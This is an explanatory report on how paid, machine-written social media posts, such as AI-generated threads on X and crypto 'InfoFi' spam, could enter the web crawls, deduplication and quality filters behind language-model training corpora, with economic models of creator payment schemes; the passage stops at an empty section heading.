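# Paid posting, machine-written text and the training data of future language models

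## How does text on the web become training data?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, learn from large collections of text, much of it copied from public web pages. Some of those pages now contain machine-written text, which a language model generated or substantially rewrote. Some of that text exists because of paid posting, in which a platform or advertising network pays authors by the post, view or reaction. A language model lets them produce each additional post at almost no cost. Whether this text changes later models depends first on how web pages get into training sets.

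In mid-2026 an account on X (formerly Twitter) posted a thread telling an invented story about a woman on trial for stealing millions from her own company. In the story, her nine-year-old son walks into the courtroom and offers to name the people who framed her. The account's owner, who describes himself as a 21-year-old trader in Nigeria, says he prompts ChatGPT or Grok, the chatbot of X's parent company xAI, when he needs a new story. Another of his threads drew 1.5 million views in two days, and X paid him every two weeks.

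The scheme that paid him, X's *Creator Revenue Sharing*, required a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and 5 million organic impressions within three months. An impression is one display of a post to one user, and the payout depended partly on impressions from verified users. X closed the scheme on September 7, 2026. Its successor, the *Original Content Rewards Program*, still bases payouts on impressions, but counts only "qualified" ones on original content.

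The thread could reach a later model in several ways, most directly through X itself. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms of service, records a clause in X's terms, in a version dated October 9, 2026, that lets X train its own AI models on what users post. A story that Grok wrote can thus become training text for a later Grok. The same licence, as ConductAtlas quotes it, allows X to make posts available to other companies and to republish them on other media. Someone could also copy the thread to an ordinary web page, where a crawler, a program that visits pages and saves them, could find it. These are only possibilities, and a clause that permits training does not show that this particular thread is in any training set.

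Copying matters more where a platform blocks crawlers. *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month* (Michelle, 2026) describes a Mississippi man who says he earns more than $10,000 a month from fictional posts made with the help of AI and meant to spark outrage. Facebook blocks Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw on, from most or all of its pages, according to *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024). His posts would have to appear elsewhere before Common Crawl could collect them.

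### Pretraining and tokens

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text, which is called the pretraining corpus. The second, post-training, turns the model into an assistant with chosen behaviour, for instance by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they rated highly. Web crawls matter mainly for pretraining.

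The task in pretraining is to predict the next token. A token is the unit into which software cuts text, typically a word or a piece of a word. As Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe it, the model produces a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, training adjusts the model's parameters to make this sum as small as possible:

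−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

Suppose a page contains the words "The judge looked at the boy", and the model, given the first five, assigns "boy" a probability of 1%. The training step adjusts the model's parameters so that this probability is slightly higher next time. The calculation doesn't include who wrote the page, why they wrote it or whether it is true, so a token from an invented court scene counts as much as one from a report of a real trial. People don't add that information either, because, as Baack points out, the corpora are too large for anyone to label or review by hand.

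A single thread is a tiny fraction of a training corpus. Penedo and colleagues' FineWeb corpus holds 15 trillion tokens. A 600-word thread is roughly 800 tokens, or one part in 19 billion. If paid posting changes a model, it does so through a large volume of similar text.

### What Common Crawl collects

Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. Because that takes considerable resources and expertise, many builders of training sets start from Common Crawl instead. This small California nonprofit, founded in 2007, saves public web pages and gives away the copies in regular snapshots, recently one a month. By its own count, the November 2026 snapshot holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the crawler ran from June 2 to June 18 and captured 2.10 billion pages from 40.8 million hosts. Nearly a quarter of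 the addresses, 479 million, were new to the archive. New writing can enter the archive within weeks, but the number of new addresses is only a rough guide to how fast it does, because old text can appear at a new address and existing pages can change.

Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Baack that its share of all web addresses is "very, very small", although people sometimes say that language models have trained on the whole internet. The sample is also skewed. The crawler favours domains that many other sites link to, the collection leans heavily towards English, and a growing number of sites, including the *New York Times* and Facebook, block the crawler. A copy of the courtroom thread is much more likely to be collected from a well-linked entertainment site than from an obscure blog.

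Common Crawl deliberately does little sorting. It keeps hate speech, for example, because some researchers study it. Developers therefore train on filtered versions of the archive. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used one. The true number may be higher, because the developers of some popular models, including GPT-4, disclosed nothing about their data. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the dataset for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT.

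### From crawl to corpus

Language model developers often treat how they prepare training data as a trade secret, so outsiders know about the process mostly from open projects. Those projects follow broadly the same steps but differ in the order and thresholds they use.

A saved web page is a file of code in which menus, cookie notices and advertisements surround the main text, so the first step is to extract that text. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version of each snapshot, but Penedo and colleagues found too much leftover menu text in it. They trained small models of 1.71 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens, either from that version or from text they had extracted from the raw pages. The models were otherwise identical, and those trained on the newly extracted text performed clearly better on standard tests.

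Extraction also discards context. *CuraWeb* (2026) strips out advertising at this stage, so a page's text is kept without the adverts that paid for it. *CORTEX* (2026) compares its own pipeline with four others, and only its own recovers metadata such as the date of publication. Losing this context makes it harder to tell later whether a passage is older than ChatGPT, and harder still to tell whether somebody was paid to write it.

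A small classifier estimates the language of each document, and dataset builders keep documents that score above a threshold, such as 0.65 for English in FineWeb or 0.5 in *CuraWeb*. They also use blocklists of web addresses to remove adult sites and, in some projects, known spam.

Removing duplicates shrinks the pile far more. *CuraWeb*'s builders started with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of crawls and had 41.4 billion left once they had deleted exact copies. Their blocklist then took out only another 5.5%. Exact copies are easy to find, because a program can compute a short fingerprint of each document, a hash, and keep one document per fingerprint. Near-copies need a cleverer method, and a common one is MinHash. Penedo and colleagues broke each document into overlapping five-word sequences, ran 112 hash functions over them and kept the smallest value that each function gave.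 Two documents agree on any one of these values with probability s, where s is the number of five-word sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two together. The 112 values go into 14 buckets of 8, and two documents count as duplicates if all 8 values match in at least one bucket. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 77% at s = 0.75 and to about 5% at s = 0.5. A repost of the courtroom thread with one sentence changed would almost certainly go. A new thread with the same plot in different words would stay, since the method compares wording and nothing else.

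How widely the builders search for duplicates also matters. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first removed near-copies across all 96 snapshots, working back from the newest, and their models hardly improved. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the data that remained was worse than the nine tenths they had deleted, with more advertising and more incoherent lists of keywords. The remaining text had no near-copy in any later crawl, and much of it was junk. They settled on deduplicating each snapshot separately, so a page that stays online for years can enter FineWeb many times. The builders of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, instead remove exact copies across the whole collection and keep the most recently crawled document from each cluster of duplicates.

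Quality filters select which of the remaining pages to train on. Some are simple rules. C4, an early corpus from Google, dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark, a rule that alone deletes around 30% of the tokens. *Olmo 3* reports that a language filter and a set of rules, including ones against spam phrases and repetition within a document, cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Other filters are trained classifiers. OpenAI filtered the web data for GPT-3 with a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. FineWeb-Edu keeps the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb that a classifier rated as highly educational. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) describes a filter that uses a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to score text by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text.

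Penedo and colleagues judged the quality of a filter's output by how well models trained on it scored on tests of general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. That is a sensible criterion for building a corpus, but it does not measure whether a page is true or whether a person wrote it. The number of machine-written pages that get past such filters must be measured separately.

Finally, developers mix the filtered web text with other sources, such as books, Wikipedia, research papers and code, and decide how much weight each gets. They may also repeat the documents they rate best, as the *Olmo 3* team does. If source i makes up a share w_i of the training text, and a share m_i of that source is machine-written, the machine-written share of the whole is Σ w_i m_i. A source with a lot of machine-written text therefore adds little to the total if its weight is small, and developers can change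 the total considerably by adjusting the weights alone.

Web text takes time to become training data. The crawls used for *Olmo 3* stop at the end of 2024. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a project on Portuguese models, processed mainly crawls from 2025 and kept about 6 billion tokens. A thread posted in mid-2026 is too recent for either corpus and could only be included in a later one.

### Contamination and synthetic data

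Machine-written text gets into training sets in two very different ways, and discussions of the subject often run them together. Synthetic data is machine-written text that developers make or select on purpose. They might have a model write ten thousand algebra problems with solutions, check the answers by computer, throw out the wrong ones and add the rest. Contamination is the entry of machine-written text into a corpus without its builders choosing or labelling it. (In the literature on testing models, the same word often means that test questions have leaked into the training data, which is a separate problem.)

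Synthetic data and contamination can contain the same words, but they differ in what the developer knows and controls. A developer using synthetic data knows which model wrote the text, what prompt produced it and how much of it there is, and can set its weight in the training mix or remove it. When machine-written text enters as contamination, the developer can only estimate its source and amount afterward. Such text is still contamination if it passes a quality filter. If a classifier accepts the courtroom story because its prose is tidy, the developer has selected a web page but has not chosen to train on machine-written text.

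Evidence about synthetic data that a laboratory generates and checks is weak evidence about unsorted machine-written text from the web, and the reverse is also true. A laboratory's success in training on billions of tokens from its own models does not show that unsorted stories from paid accounts are harmless. Similarly, if a model gets worse in an experiment when trained on raw, unchecked output, that does not show that training on checked algebra problems is a mistake.

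### The four links

For paid posting to change future models by way of the web, four things have to be true:

1. Payment raises the output of machine-written text above what people would have posted anyway.
2. Crawlers collect that text.
3. The text survives duplicate removal and quality filters and enters a pretraining corpus.
4. Training on it changes the model, whether in its abilities, in the values it expresses or, over several generations, through model collapse, a progressive loss of accuracy and variety.

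Any of these can be true while another is false. Payment might produce many stories on a platform that crawlers can't access. Crawlers might collect the stories, but a spam filter might then delete them. The web might also fill with machine-written pages that have nothing to do with payment per view, such as product descriptions in online shops, and those could enter a corpus and change a model even if platforms stopped paying. A rising share of machine-written pages therefore doesn't prove that payment caused the rise.

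If payment adds A tokens of machine-written text to the web, crawlers collect a fraction c of them, and filters keep a fraction f of those, then A × c × f tokens reach the corpus. A very small value for any one factor can keep the total small even when the others are large. The total alone doesn't determine the effect on the model. A model might train on a great deal of such text with no measurable change, or shift noticeably after training on a small amount if the text is unusual enough and all leans the same way.

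## Why does paying by the post or the view favour machine-written text?

A language model makes posts easier to write, but how much extra text this produces depends on what the payer rewards. A producer, meaning anyone who posts for money, can try to earn more by posting more often or by posting something better, and payment rules differ in how much they reward each.

### Five ways to pay

The simplest pay rule is a fee per post. Someone who gets $15 a piece doubles their income by doubling their output, and earns nothing extra for better work unless the buyer starts rejecting pieces. This incentive to write fast, thin pieces is older than language models. Around 2009, Demand Media, a company that chose topics by looking for search terms with high advertising prices, paid freelancers $15 to $20 a piece and published more than 4,000 articles and videos a day (Zou and Xu, *After One-Click Video*,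 2026).

Under a flat rate per thousand impressions, a better post earns more if more people view it, but publishing many posts can make up for low quality. Ten thousand pages that each draw five visitors a day earn as much as one page that draws fifty thousand. If each page costs $10 to write, only the popular page is worth making, but if each costs a cent, the ten thousand less popular pages are worth making too.

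An advertising share works in much the same way, except that the pay per thousand views depends on advertisers' bids, so a producer also gains by writing about the topics advertisers pay most for. Site owners who carry Google's advertisements keep about 68% of what advertisers spend through Google Ads, according to Google's *AdSense revenue share*. YouTube pools the advertising money from Shorts, its short-video service, and divides it by each creator's share of "engaged views" in a country. Creators keep 45% of their allocation. In YouTube's own example, a video with 1% of the views in a £90,000 pool earns £405.

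When creators are paid from a fixed pool, each still gains by posting more, but the total doesn't grow, so much of the gain comes out of other creators' pay. In 2020 TikTok set up a $200 million fund for American creators and split it by views. Zou and Xu cite one well-known creator who reported that his pay fell from about 5 cents per thousand views to 2.5 as more people joined.

A subscription share divides money from subscribers instead of advertisers. YouTube does this with part of its Premium revenue. For its Kindle+ reading service, Amazon sets the size of a fund every month and divides it among authors according to pages read. Under Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle+*, an author earns only the first time a subscriber reads a given page. If a reader abandons a book on page five, the author is paid for five pages, so holding a reader matters more than attracting a click. Publishing many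 books still pays, because a hundred books each abandoned on page five earn as much as one 500-page book that somebody finishes. By Amazon's count, authors in the programme behind the fund earned $67.0 million in June 2026.

Apart from the fee per post, all of these rules reward quality only as far as it shows up in views, pages or reactions, which are imperfect measures of it. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) compares posts by the same author and finds that the AI-assisted ones get more engagement. The AI-assisted posts are longer, contain fewer links and more often ask for comments, shares or follows. Together these features account for most of the association, and none of them requires a post to be better.

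### The free-entry result

Suppose that a platform pays out a total of P a day, that n posts share it equally on average, and that each post costs c to make. The expected profit on a post is

P/n − c

As long as this is above zero, somebody can gain by adding another post. Producers stop when it reaches zero, which happens at

n = P/c

Suppose, for illustration, that a platform pays out $10,000 a day and a post costs $10 in somebody's time. Producers can make 1,000 posts a day before their total costs reach the payout. If a language model cuts the cost to one cent a post, they can make a million. Either way, producers spend $10,000 a day and, as a group, end up no richer.

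*Search Contests* (2026) reaches the same total in a model where each competitor may make many attempts. N players compete for a prize W, pay c for every attempt and stop once they have one good enough to keep. Each makes W/(Nc) attempts on average, so together they make W/c and spend the whole value of the prize. The result doesn't depend on how good a typical attempt is. Contestants don't publish their rejected attempts, but somebody who is paid by the view has little reason not to post every attempt. In *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry* (2012), where people choose freely whether to take part, the cost of entry determines contributors' profits, so more generous pay mostly attracts more contributors.

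The derivation holds P constant, so it fits a fixed pool exactly. It also fits a rate per thousand impressions if readers have limited time, because total pay is then the rate multiplied by a fixed number of views. It doesn't fit a fee per post. A buyer with a budget of $10,000 who pays $15 per post gets about 667 posts, however little they cost to write. The number rises only if the buyer notices that producers would accept less and cuts the fee.

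The fall in cost makes it harder for people who write by hand to break even. At $1 per thousand views, the platform's $10,000 pays for 10 million views. A post that costs $10 to write needs 10,000 views to break even, which used to be the average. With a million posts the average is 10, so a human writer needs a thousand times the average audience. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models a market in which the least skilled creators leave, a middle group uses AI, and only the most skilled keep working by hand. Readers are also worse off in that model, because each additional AI item makes it harder to find what they want.

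Some of the extra posts serve readers whom nobody served before. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) argues that people want far more specialised material than human writers can afford to make. At the rate above, a post for 50 enthusiasts earns five cents, which is too little to pay a person for an hour's work but more than the one cent it costs to generate the post by machine.

### What holds the number down

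P/c is an upper limit based on assumptions that real platforms break in several ways. The most basic constraint is attention. If a million posts share 10 million views, they average ten each, but real views are spread far less evenly. Zou and Xu cite a 2018 analysis in which the top 3% of YouTube channels received more than 85% of views. Most posts would therefore earn nothing, which deters a writer who spends an hour on each post more than a producer who can make a thousand posts for what one costs the writer.

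A cap on posts per account works only if accounts are scarce, because a producer who can get accounts for free can open more of them. In 2023 Amazon limited each account on its self-publishing service to three new books a day. If an extra account costs a producer $3 a day to get and maintain, a cap of three posts a day adds $1 to the cost of each post and reduces the illustrative million posts to about 10,000. A direct charge of 10 cents per post would reduce the million to about 91,000, but it would also fall on people who post for no money. *Entry Barriers in Content Markets* (2025) reviews earlier work in which such barriers improve a market, and Zhang and Zhang propose a tax on the volume of AI content.

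Many schemes pay only accounts above a minimum audience. TikTok's threshold in August 2026 was 100,000 views in 30 days, according to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), and from February 2027 YouTube will require 10 million Shorts views in 90 days. On the illustrative platform, which has 300 million views a month, at most 3,000 accounts could pass TikTok's threshold. But these thresholds apply to an account's total views, so an account can pass TikTok's with ten thousand posts of ten views each or with one post of 100,000. They are therefore more likely to exclude occasional writers than mass producers.

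Ranking could do more, because a platform can decline to show weak posts. Ghosh and Hummel (2014), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Rank-Order Mechanisms for User-Generated Content*, show that when there is a great deal of attention to win, displaying posts in order of their ratings draws better contributions than dividing attention in proportion to the ratings. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, derive an "attention cliff", in which a platform that maximises its advertising revenue gives no attention to creators below a certain ability. If the platform can also pay cash, then under a mild condition it pays only the ablest creators. If real platforms could do this accurately, low-quality posts would earn nothing, however many were produced.

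A platform has to find out which posts are good, usually by showing them to people. Nguyen (2025), in *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic*, finds that guaranteeing new posts some early impressions is the most effective way to encourage quality for a given amount of attention. But with a million new posts a day, guaranteeing each one 100 impressions would take 100 million views, ten times what the illustrative platform has.

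Zou and Xu, who make videos for a living, build a toy model of this problem. A new video initially goes to 100 trial viewers and, if it does well, to 500 and then 2,500. The total number of trial views is fixed, so as supply grows, each video gets fewer trial viewers and chance plays a larger part in which ones advance. Good videos start as 5% of the supply. If mediocre videos triple the supply, almost everything that reaches the top round is still good. At ten times the original supply, only about 12% is good, and at a hundred times, about 0.1%. The parameters are guesses. When Zou and Xu halve or double them one at a time, the point at which good videos become a minority in the top round ranges from roughly three to forty times the original supply. If producers learn to make videos that just pass the trial, tripling the supply cuts the good share of the top round to about 7%. The model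 spreads trial views over all new videos, but a platform could refuse trials to accounts with a record of junk. Zou and Xu expect platforms to protect established accounts and narrow the way in for new ones, at the expense of talented unknowns.

### Chaimanowong's model of what gets made

The free-entry formula treats all posts alike. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, Chaimanowong (2026) instead asks which kinds of item a generator overproduces, and whether a platform can correct the mix through pay alone.

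The model covers a single topic, such as pictures of a dog playing with a tennis ball, within which tastes vary. Each variety is a point x, and p(x) is the density of consumers who prefer it. Creators have the same spread of tastes. Each creator does one of three things:

1. make an item of their own preferred variety by hand, at cost c (here the cost of manual work only);
2. generate an item for nothing, in which case its variety is a random draw from the generator's distribution g;
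3. leave, and earn nothing.

Let q(x) be the density of items on the platform. Consumers look only at items close to their taste, and the number of likes around x is p^α q^(1−α), where α lies between 0 and 1. Each like brings in one unit of revenue, and the platform keeps a share γ. Dividing the creators' part by the number of items gives the revenue of one item:

(1 − γ)(p/q)^α

An item therefore earns more where consumers are many and items few. Nobody leaves, because generating is free and always earns something. If b(x) is the share of creators at x who generate, and B is that share across all creators, the supply of items is

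q(x) = (1 − b(x)) p(x) + B g(x)

In equilibrium the creators' choices produce this q, and given this q no creator could earn more by choosing differently.

The outcome depends on the ratio p/g. Varieties that the generator produces more often than people want them are oversupplied, and those it rarely produces are undersupplied. Suppose half of consumers want spaniels and half want greyhounds, and the generator draws a spaniel 90% of the time. In one of Chaimanowong's worked examples, α is ½, γ is 0.85 and c is 0.15. If everyone generated, a spaniel would earn 0.112, a greyhound 0.335 and an average draw 0.134. A handmade greyhound would leave 0.185 after costs, so some creators make greyhounds by hand until doing so is no more profitable than generating. By then about 5% of creators work by hand, and greyhounds are still only 14% of the items. If the generator improves and draws greyhounds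 20% of the time, a handmade greyhound would leave 0.087 after costs and a generated item would earn 0.142 on average, so everyone generates.

To bring people back, the platform pays a bonus on every item whose revenue reaches a threshold, whether it was made by hand or generated. The platform needs no detector, because items reach the threshold only in varieties that are in short supply, which are the ones the generator underproduces. With the 90% generator, the platform's profit is highest at a bonus of about 0.09. Roughly 20% of creators then work by hand, greyhounds rise to 28% of the items, and the platform earns about 2% more than without the bonus. Generated greyhounds earn the bonus too, and no threshold removes all generated items. With the better generator, the platform profits most by paying no bonus and letting everyone generate. The benefit to human work therefore depends on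 the generator being rather bad at some of what people want. The example also assumes that the platform keeps 85% of revenue, whereas Chaimanowong gives 30% to 45% as typical.

A more serious limitation is that each creator in this model makes at most one item. The generator can change the mix of items but can't increase their number, so the model leaves out mass production. Suppose anyone could generate as many items as they liked at a tiny cost ε. They would continue until an average draw earned ε, and the number of items would grow in proportion to (1/ε)^(1/α). With α at ½, a thousandfold fall in cost would allow a millionfold rise in items, far beyond P/c. This is because the formula for likes assumes that more items always bring more likes, which can't hold at such a scale. At α = 1 the likes stop growing and the result is P/c again.

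The bonus may not work after the change either. One draw in ten from the 90% generator is a greyhound, so a bonus of 0.09 adds at most 0.009 to the expected value of each draw. A producer whose draws cost almost nothing would keep drawing until greyhounds were too common to meet the threshold, and the people who made them by hand would lose the bonus as well. Chaimanowong's scheme could plausibly correct a skewed mix among creators with limited output, but little in the model suggests that it would stop a content farm.

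### Labelling rules and hidden AI use

A platform can also require creators to label AI content and penalise those who don't. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model such a rule. A handmade item has quality 1 and costs c. An AI item has quality v and costs δc, with δ below 1. Consumers who see an AI label value the item at only fv, where f runs from 0 to 1 and is low for creators whose audiences care most about authenticity. The platform's detector is right with probability d. If it catches a creator who hid AI use, consumers discount the item by a further factor k and the platform imposes a penalty F. With γ again as the platform's share, a creator's payoffs are:

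- no AI: 1 − γ − c
- AI with a label: (1 − γ)fv − δc
- AI without a label: (1 − γ)[d(fkv − F) + (1 − d)v] − δc

Whether creators use AI depends on their value of f. This example uses Wu and colleagues' illustrative values, γ = 0.3, c = 0.5, d = 0.6 and k = 0.8, and assumes that AI halves the cost and that AI items are as good as handmade ones (v = 1). The platform's best penalty is then just high enough that nobody hides their use of AI. Creators with f above 0.64 use AI and label it, and the rest work by hand. The rule reduces the share of creators using AI from about 60% to 36%. It also raises the platform's profit from 0.268 to 0.281, because the creators who give up AI are the ones whose audiences would have marked AI items down most.

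At v = 1.5 the rule no longer raises the platform's earnings, which are 0.315 with it and 0.320 without it. The best penalty is now about 0.31, and creators with f between 0.32 and 0.53 hide their AI use because their audiences dislike the label enough to make disclosure unattractive, while the AI item is good enough to justify the risk. A penalty that stopped them would also drive away items that consumers value. If AI items are better still, everybody uses AI and the best penalty is zero.

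Wu and colleagues conclude that a labelling rule raises a platform's profit only when both the quality of AI content and the saving in cost are moderate, and that it always lowers creators' total earnings. Once AI content is valuable enough, a more accurate detector reduces the platform's profit under the rule, because more good items end up with a label that puts people off. A platform that cares about revenue may therefore have little interest in finding out how much of its content is machine-written.

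This model, too, gives each creator a single item and applies the penalty to each item separately. A producer with thousands of nearly free posts could accept the loss of those the detector catches, unless the platform closed whole accounts and new accounts were hard to get. Wu and colleagues also assume that people wrongly flagged by the detector can appeal successfully at no cost. Creators who hide their AI use matter most to anyone building a training corpus, because their posts carry no label that a filter could use.

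## What happened on platforms that paid for posts?

X, Facebook, Medium and a group of cryptocurrency companies have paid people for their posts, and all of them have since restricted or ended the payments. Outsiders have measured little of what followed. Most accounts of the results come from the platforms' own managers, who rarely publish the data behind them.

### X's revenue sharing

X began sharing advertising revenue with its users in July 2023. Search Engine Land reported that an account at first needed a paid subscription, 500 followers and 15 million impressions within three months to qualify, and that X later lowered the impressions threshold to 5 million and the minimum payout from $50 to $10. By 2026 the minimum was $30.

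X initially paid creators for advertisements shown among the replies to their posts, so a post that started a long argument could earn more than one that people read without replying. According to Influencer Marketing Hub's *X (Twitter) Ads Revenue Sharing*, X stopped counting those advertisements directly on November 8, 2024, and began basing pay mainly on how paying subscribers interacted with a creator's posts, though replies still brought in money.

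Anyone who met the thresholds could earn money, whatever they posted. *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (Mercante, 2026) mentions accounts that copied other people's content, collected news or provoked anger on purpose. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said in January 2026 that about half of reply spam came from people who used groups on Telegram, a messaging app, to exploit the payment scheme. Bier gave no data, and the estimate covers all reply spam, whether a person or a language model wrote it.

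On January 16, 2026, X changed its payment formula to count only views by paying subscribers in their home timeline, the feed of posts that X puts together for each user (PPC Land, 2026). Replies no longer earned anything, views by subscribers on more expensive tiers were worth more, and X said it might give long articles more weight than short posts. X also said it had more than doubled the pool of money, but didn't say how much it was.

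The new formula removed the reward for replies, which language models produce very easily. A program can write passable replies to thousands of posts a day, and each reply appears under a post that already has an audience, whereas a post in the home timeline has to get through X's ranking first. But X was now offering more for long articles, where a language model saves a writer the most time.

It also offered a $1 million prize for the best article of at least 1,000 words by an American user, judged mainly on home-timeline views by paying subscribers. The contest ran for two weeks and drew tens of thousands of entrants, according to MEXC. If there were 50,000, the prize would average $20 per entry, far more than it costs to generate 1,000 words, although only a very popular article could win. First prize went to an article alleging corruption in government contracts with the consulting firm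 Deloitte, and other winners wrote about tariffs, Greenland, welfare fraud and how to concentrate. Social Media Today puts the second prize at $250,000 and MEXC puts it at $500,000, but only the larger figure fits MEXC's reported total of $2.15 million.

PPC Land reports that Pangram, which sells a detector that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, later classified 23.9% of the X articles in its sample as fully AI-generated and another 22.9% as AI-assisted or mixed. This measurement is independent of X, but there is no comparable one from before January, so it can't show whether the prize or the extra weight for articles raised the share.

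In April X cut payments to aggregators, accounts that mostly repost other people's material. Impress Watch reproduces Bier's announcement: "All aggregators had their payouts reduced to 60% this cycle." Taken literally, an aggregator who would have earned $100 received $60, but some reports describe a 60% cut, which would have left $40. Bier announced a further 20% deduction for the next cycle and, according to Social Media Today, a permanent deduction for accounts that put "BREAKING" on every post. X was also testing tools to find a post's original author and pay that person part of the revenue.

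These measures target copying and clickbait. When someone asks a language model to reword a news item, the resulting text appears nowhere else, and a search for its original author may lead back to the account that posted it. If X's tools mainly match wording or images, the April cuts gave aggregators a reason to switch from reposting to machine rewriting. It is not known whether many did.

In March X planned to stop rewarding creators for posting about politics outside their home country, which would have affected people who write for audiences abroad. The Next Web's *X shuts down revenue sharing on September 7* reports that a rule favouring engagement from a creator's home region took effect, but Social Media Today reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, cancelled the plan after some of his favourite users complained.

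### X's replacement scheme

X replaced revenue sharing with the Original Content Rewards Program in September 2026. Allegra Jacchia, who leads X's work on products for creators, told Mercante that the new program would "focus on quality over quantity". X counts an impression as qualified if a paying subscriber sees at least half of the post in the home timeline, and it counts each subscriber only once per post. To apply, an account needs 500 verified followers and 500,000 home-timeline impressions from verified users in 90 days, not counting replies.

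The new threshold is probably harder to reach than the old one of 5 million impressions of any kind. X has about 4.4 million paying subscribers, fewer than 1% of its users, according to a company filing reported by Social Media Today. If subscribers saw no more posts than other users, an account with 5 million impressions would get at most 50,000 from subscribers, a tenth of what the new scheme requires. Subscribers presumably use X more than others, so the real gap is probably smaller.

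X excludes copied or slightly changed posts, compilations of other people's work and anything "created or posted using automated means". It also removes members who repeatedly ask readers to like, reply or repost. Social Media Today points out that the rules don't mention AI output by name, and it is unclear whether the automation rule covers the Nigerian trader's courtroom thread. ChatGPT or Grok wrote the story, which looks like automated creation, but a person chose the idea, prompted the model and posted the result. X might more easily reject the thread as misleading because it presents an invented trial as real, but that objection would not apply to a machine-written opinion column.

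X is willing to pay for some AI work. In August 2026, the month it announced the new rules, it offered $175,000 for versions of the *Odyssey* made with Grok (Hutchinson, 2026, *X offers $175K for Grok-generated versions of The Odyssey*).

X also trains its own models on posts, so Social Media Today finds it unclear whether the company is revising the payments to keep users or to improve its training data.

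It is hard to tell from the available figures whether the changes worked. X's parent company, SpaceX, reported about 350 million posts a day in its May 2026 prospectus, down from the 500 million that X reported in 2023. The older total consisted of 100 million original posts, 100 million replies and 300 million quotes and reposts. SpaceX did not break down the newer total, so the fall could reflect less spam, less reposting or fewer people talking to each other. The fall also came before the replacement scheme started.

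### Post-to-earn schemes

Other companies paid people to post on X. Their schemes were called "InfoFi", short for information finance, and rewarded users with cryptocurrency tokens for writing about crypto projects that wanted attention. The best known was Yaps, from a company called Kaito, which gathered posts from X and ranked their authors on leaderboards that carried rewards. Its community of "Yappers" on X had 157,000 members, according to Coinspeaker's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* (2026).

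A leaderboard rewards authors for ranking above others. When rivals post more, an author has to post more just to keep their rank, and a language model makes the extra posts easy to write. The value of the rewards was less predictable than a payout in dollars. Kaito's own token peaked at $2.88 in February 2025 and had lost about 80% of that value by the day X banned these schemes.

The most specific number on what they produced comes from Ki Young Ju, chief executive of the crypto data company CryptoQuant. Ju reported that bots generated 7.75 million crypto-related posts on January 9, 2026, an increase of 1,224% that CryptoQuant attributed to InfoFi. The increase implies a baseline of about 585,000 posts. If X had roughly 350 million posts a day, as SpaceX later reported, automated crypto posts made up about 2% of that day's total.

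Ju doesn't work for X, so the count is more useful than a statement by the platform. But it covers one exceptional day, and a sudden jump in automated posts doesn't by itself show who paid for them. Automated posting also differs from machine-written text. A simple script can post the same slogan a thousand times without a language model, and a person can paste in a chatbot's reply by hand.

On January 15, six days after the spike, X banned apps that reward people for posting and revoked their access to its API, the interface that outside programs use to exchange data with the platform. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) quotes the announcement, in which Bier blamed the apps for a "tremendous amount of AI slop & reply spam" and expected an improvement "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore". Bier also offered to help the developers move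 their businesses to the rival platforms Threads and Bluesky.

Kaito closed Yaps and its paid leaderboards the same day. The OECD's *X Bans AI-Driven InfoFi Apps After Spam Crisis, Causing Crypto Token Crash*, a database entry with an AI-generated summary, also lists the closure of Snaps, a similar product from Cookie DAO.

Kaito's founder, Yu Hu, wrote that the company had spent a year trying to fix the problem. It had tightened eligibility, raised the thresholds for its leaderboards, filtered accounts by their social connections and blockchain activity, and tried different incentives, but low-quality posts and spam had largely persisted. Hu blamed this partly on changes to X's algorithm and partly on competing schemes, some of which had no threshold. Hu had a commercial reason to blame competitors, but the explanation is plausible. An author whom Kaito turned away could still earn tokens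 from another scheme by posting on X. And the schemes didn't own X, so a cluttered feed mostly harmed X and its users.

Kaito's next product, Kaito Studio, lets brands choose creators who meet set criteria. Hu told users that a fully "permissionless" system, which anybody can join, was no longer viable. Creators can therefore still be paid for posts, but without the open entry that makes mass production worthwhile.

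The closures are well documented, but there is little good evidence of how they affected spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) describes how X spent 24 hours in July 2026, six months after the ban, posting live updates about a campaign against chatbot spam. So the ban hadn't solved the problem, though it may have reduced it. Pangram's measurement, also from after the ban, uses roughly a million posts that users of its browser extension had agreed to share, according to 404 Media. It covers what those users saw, so it is a poor guide to spam that nobody reads.

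Even a daily count of spam from before and after January 15 would be hard to interpret, because X stopped paying for replies one day after it banned the apps. Comparing crypto posts with posts on other subjects would help. The end of pay for replies affected both, but the ban mainly affected crypto, so a larger fall in crypto spam would suggest that the ban had an effect. Bier's statements don't establish how much spam each source of payment caused. If about half of reply spam came from people gaming revenue sharing, InfoFi could have caused at most the other half, unless the same replies earned money from both.

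### Facebook's bonuses

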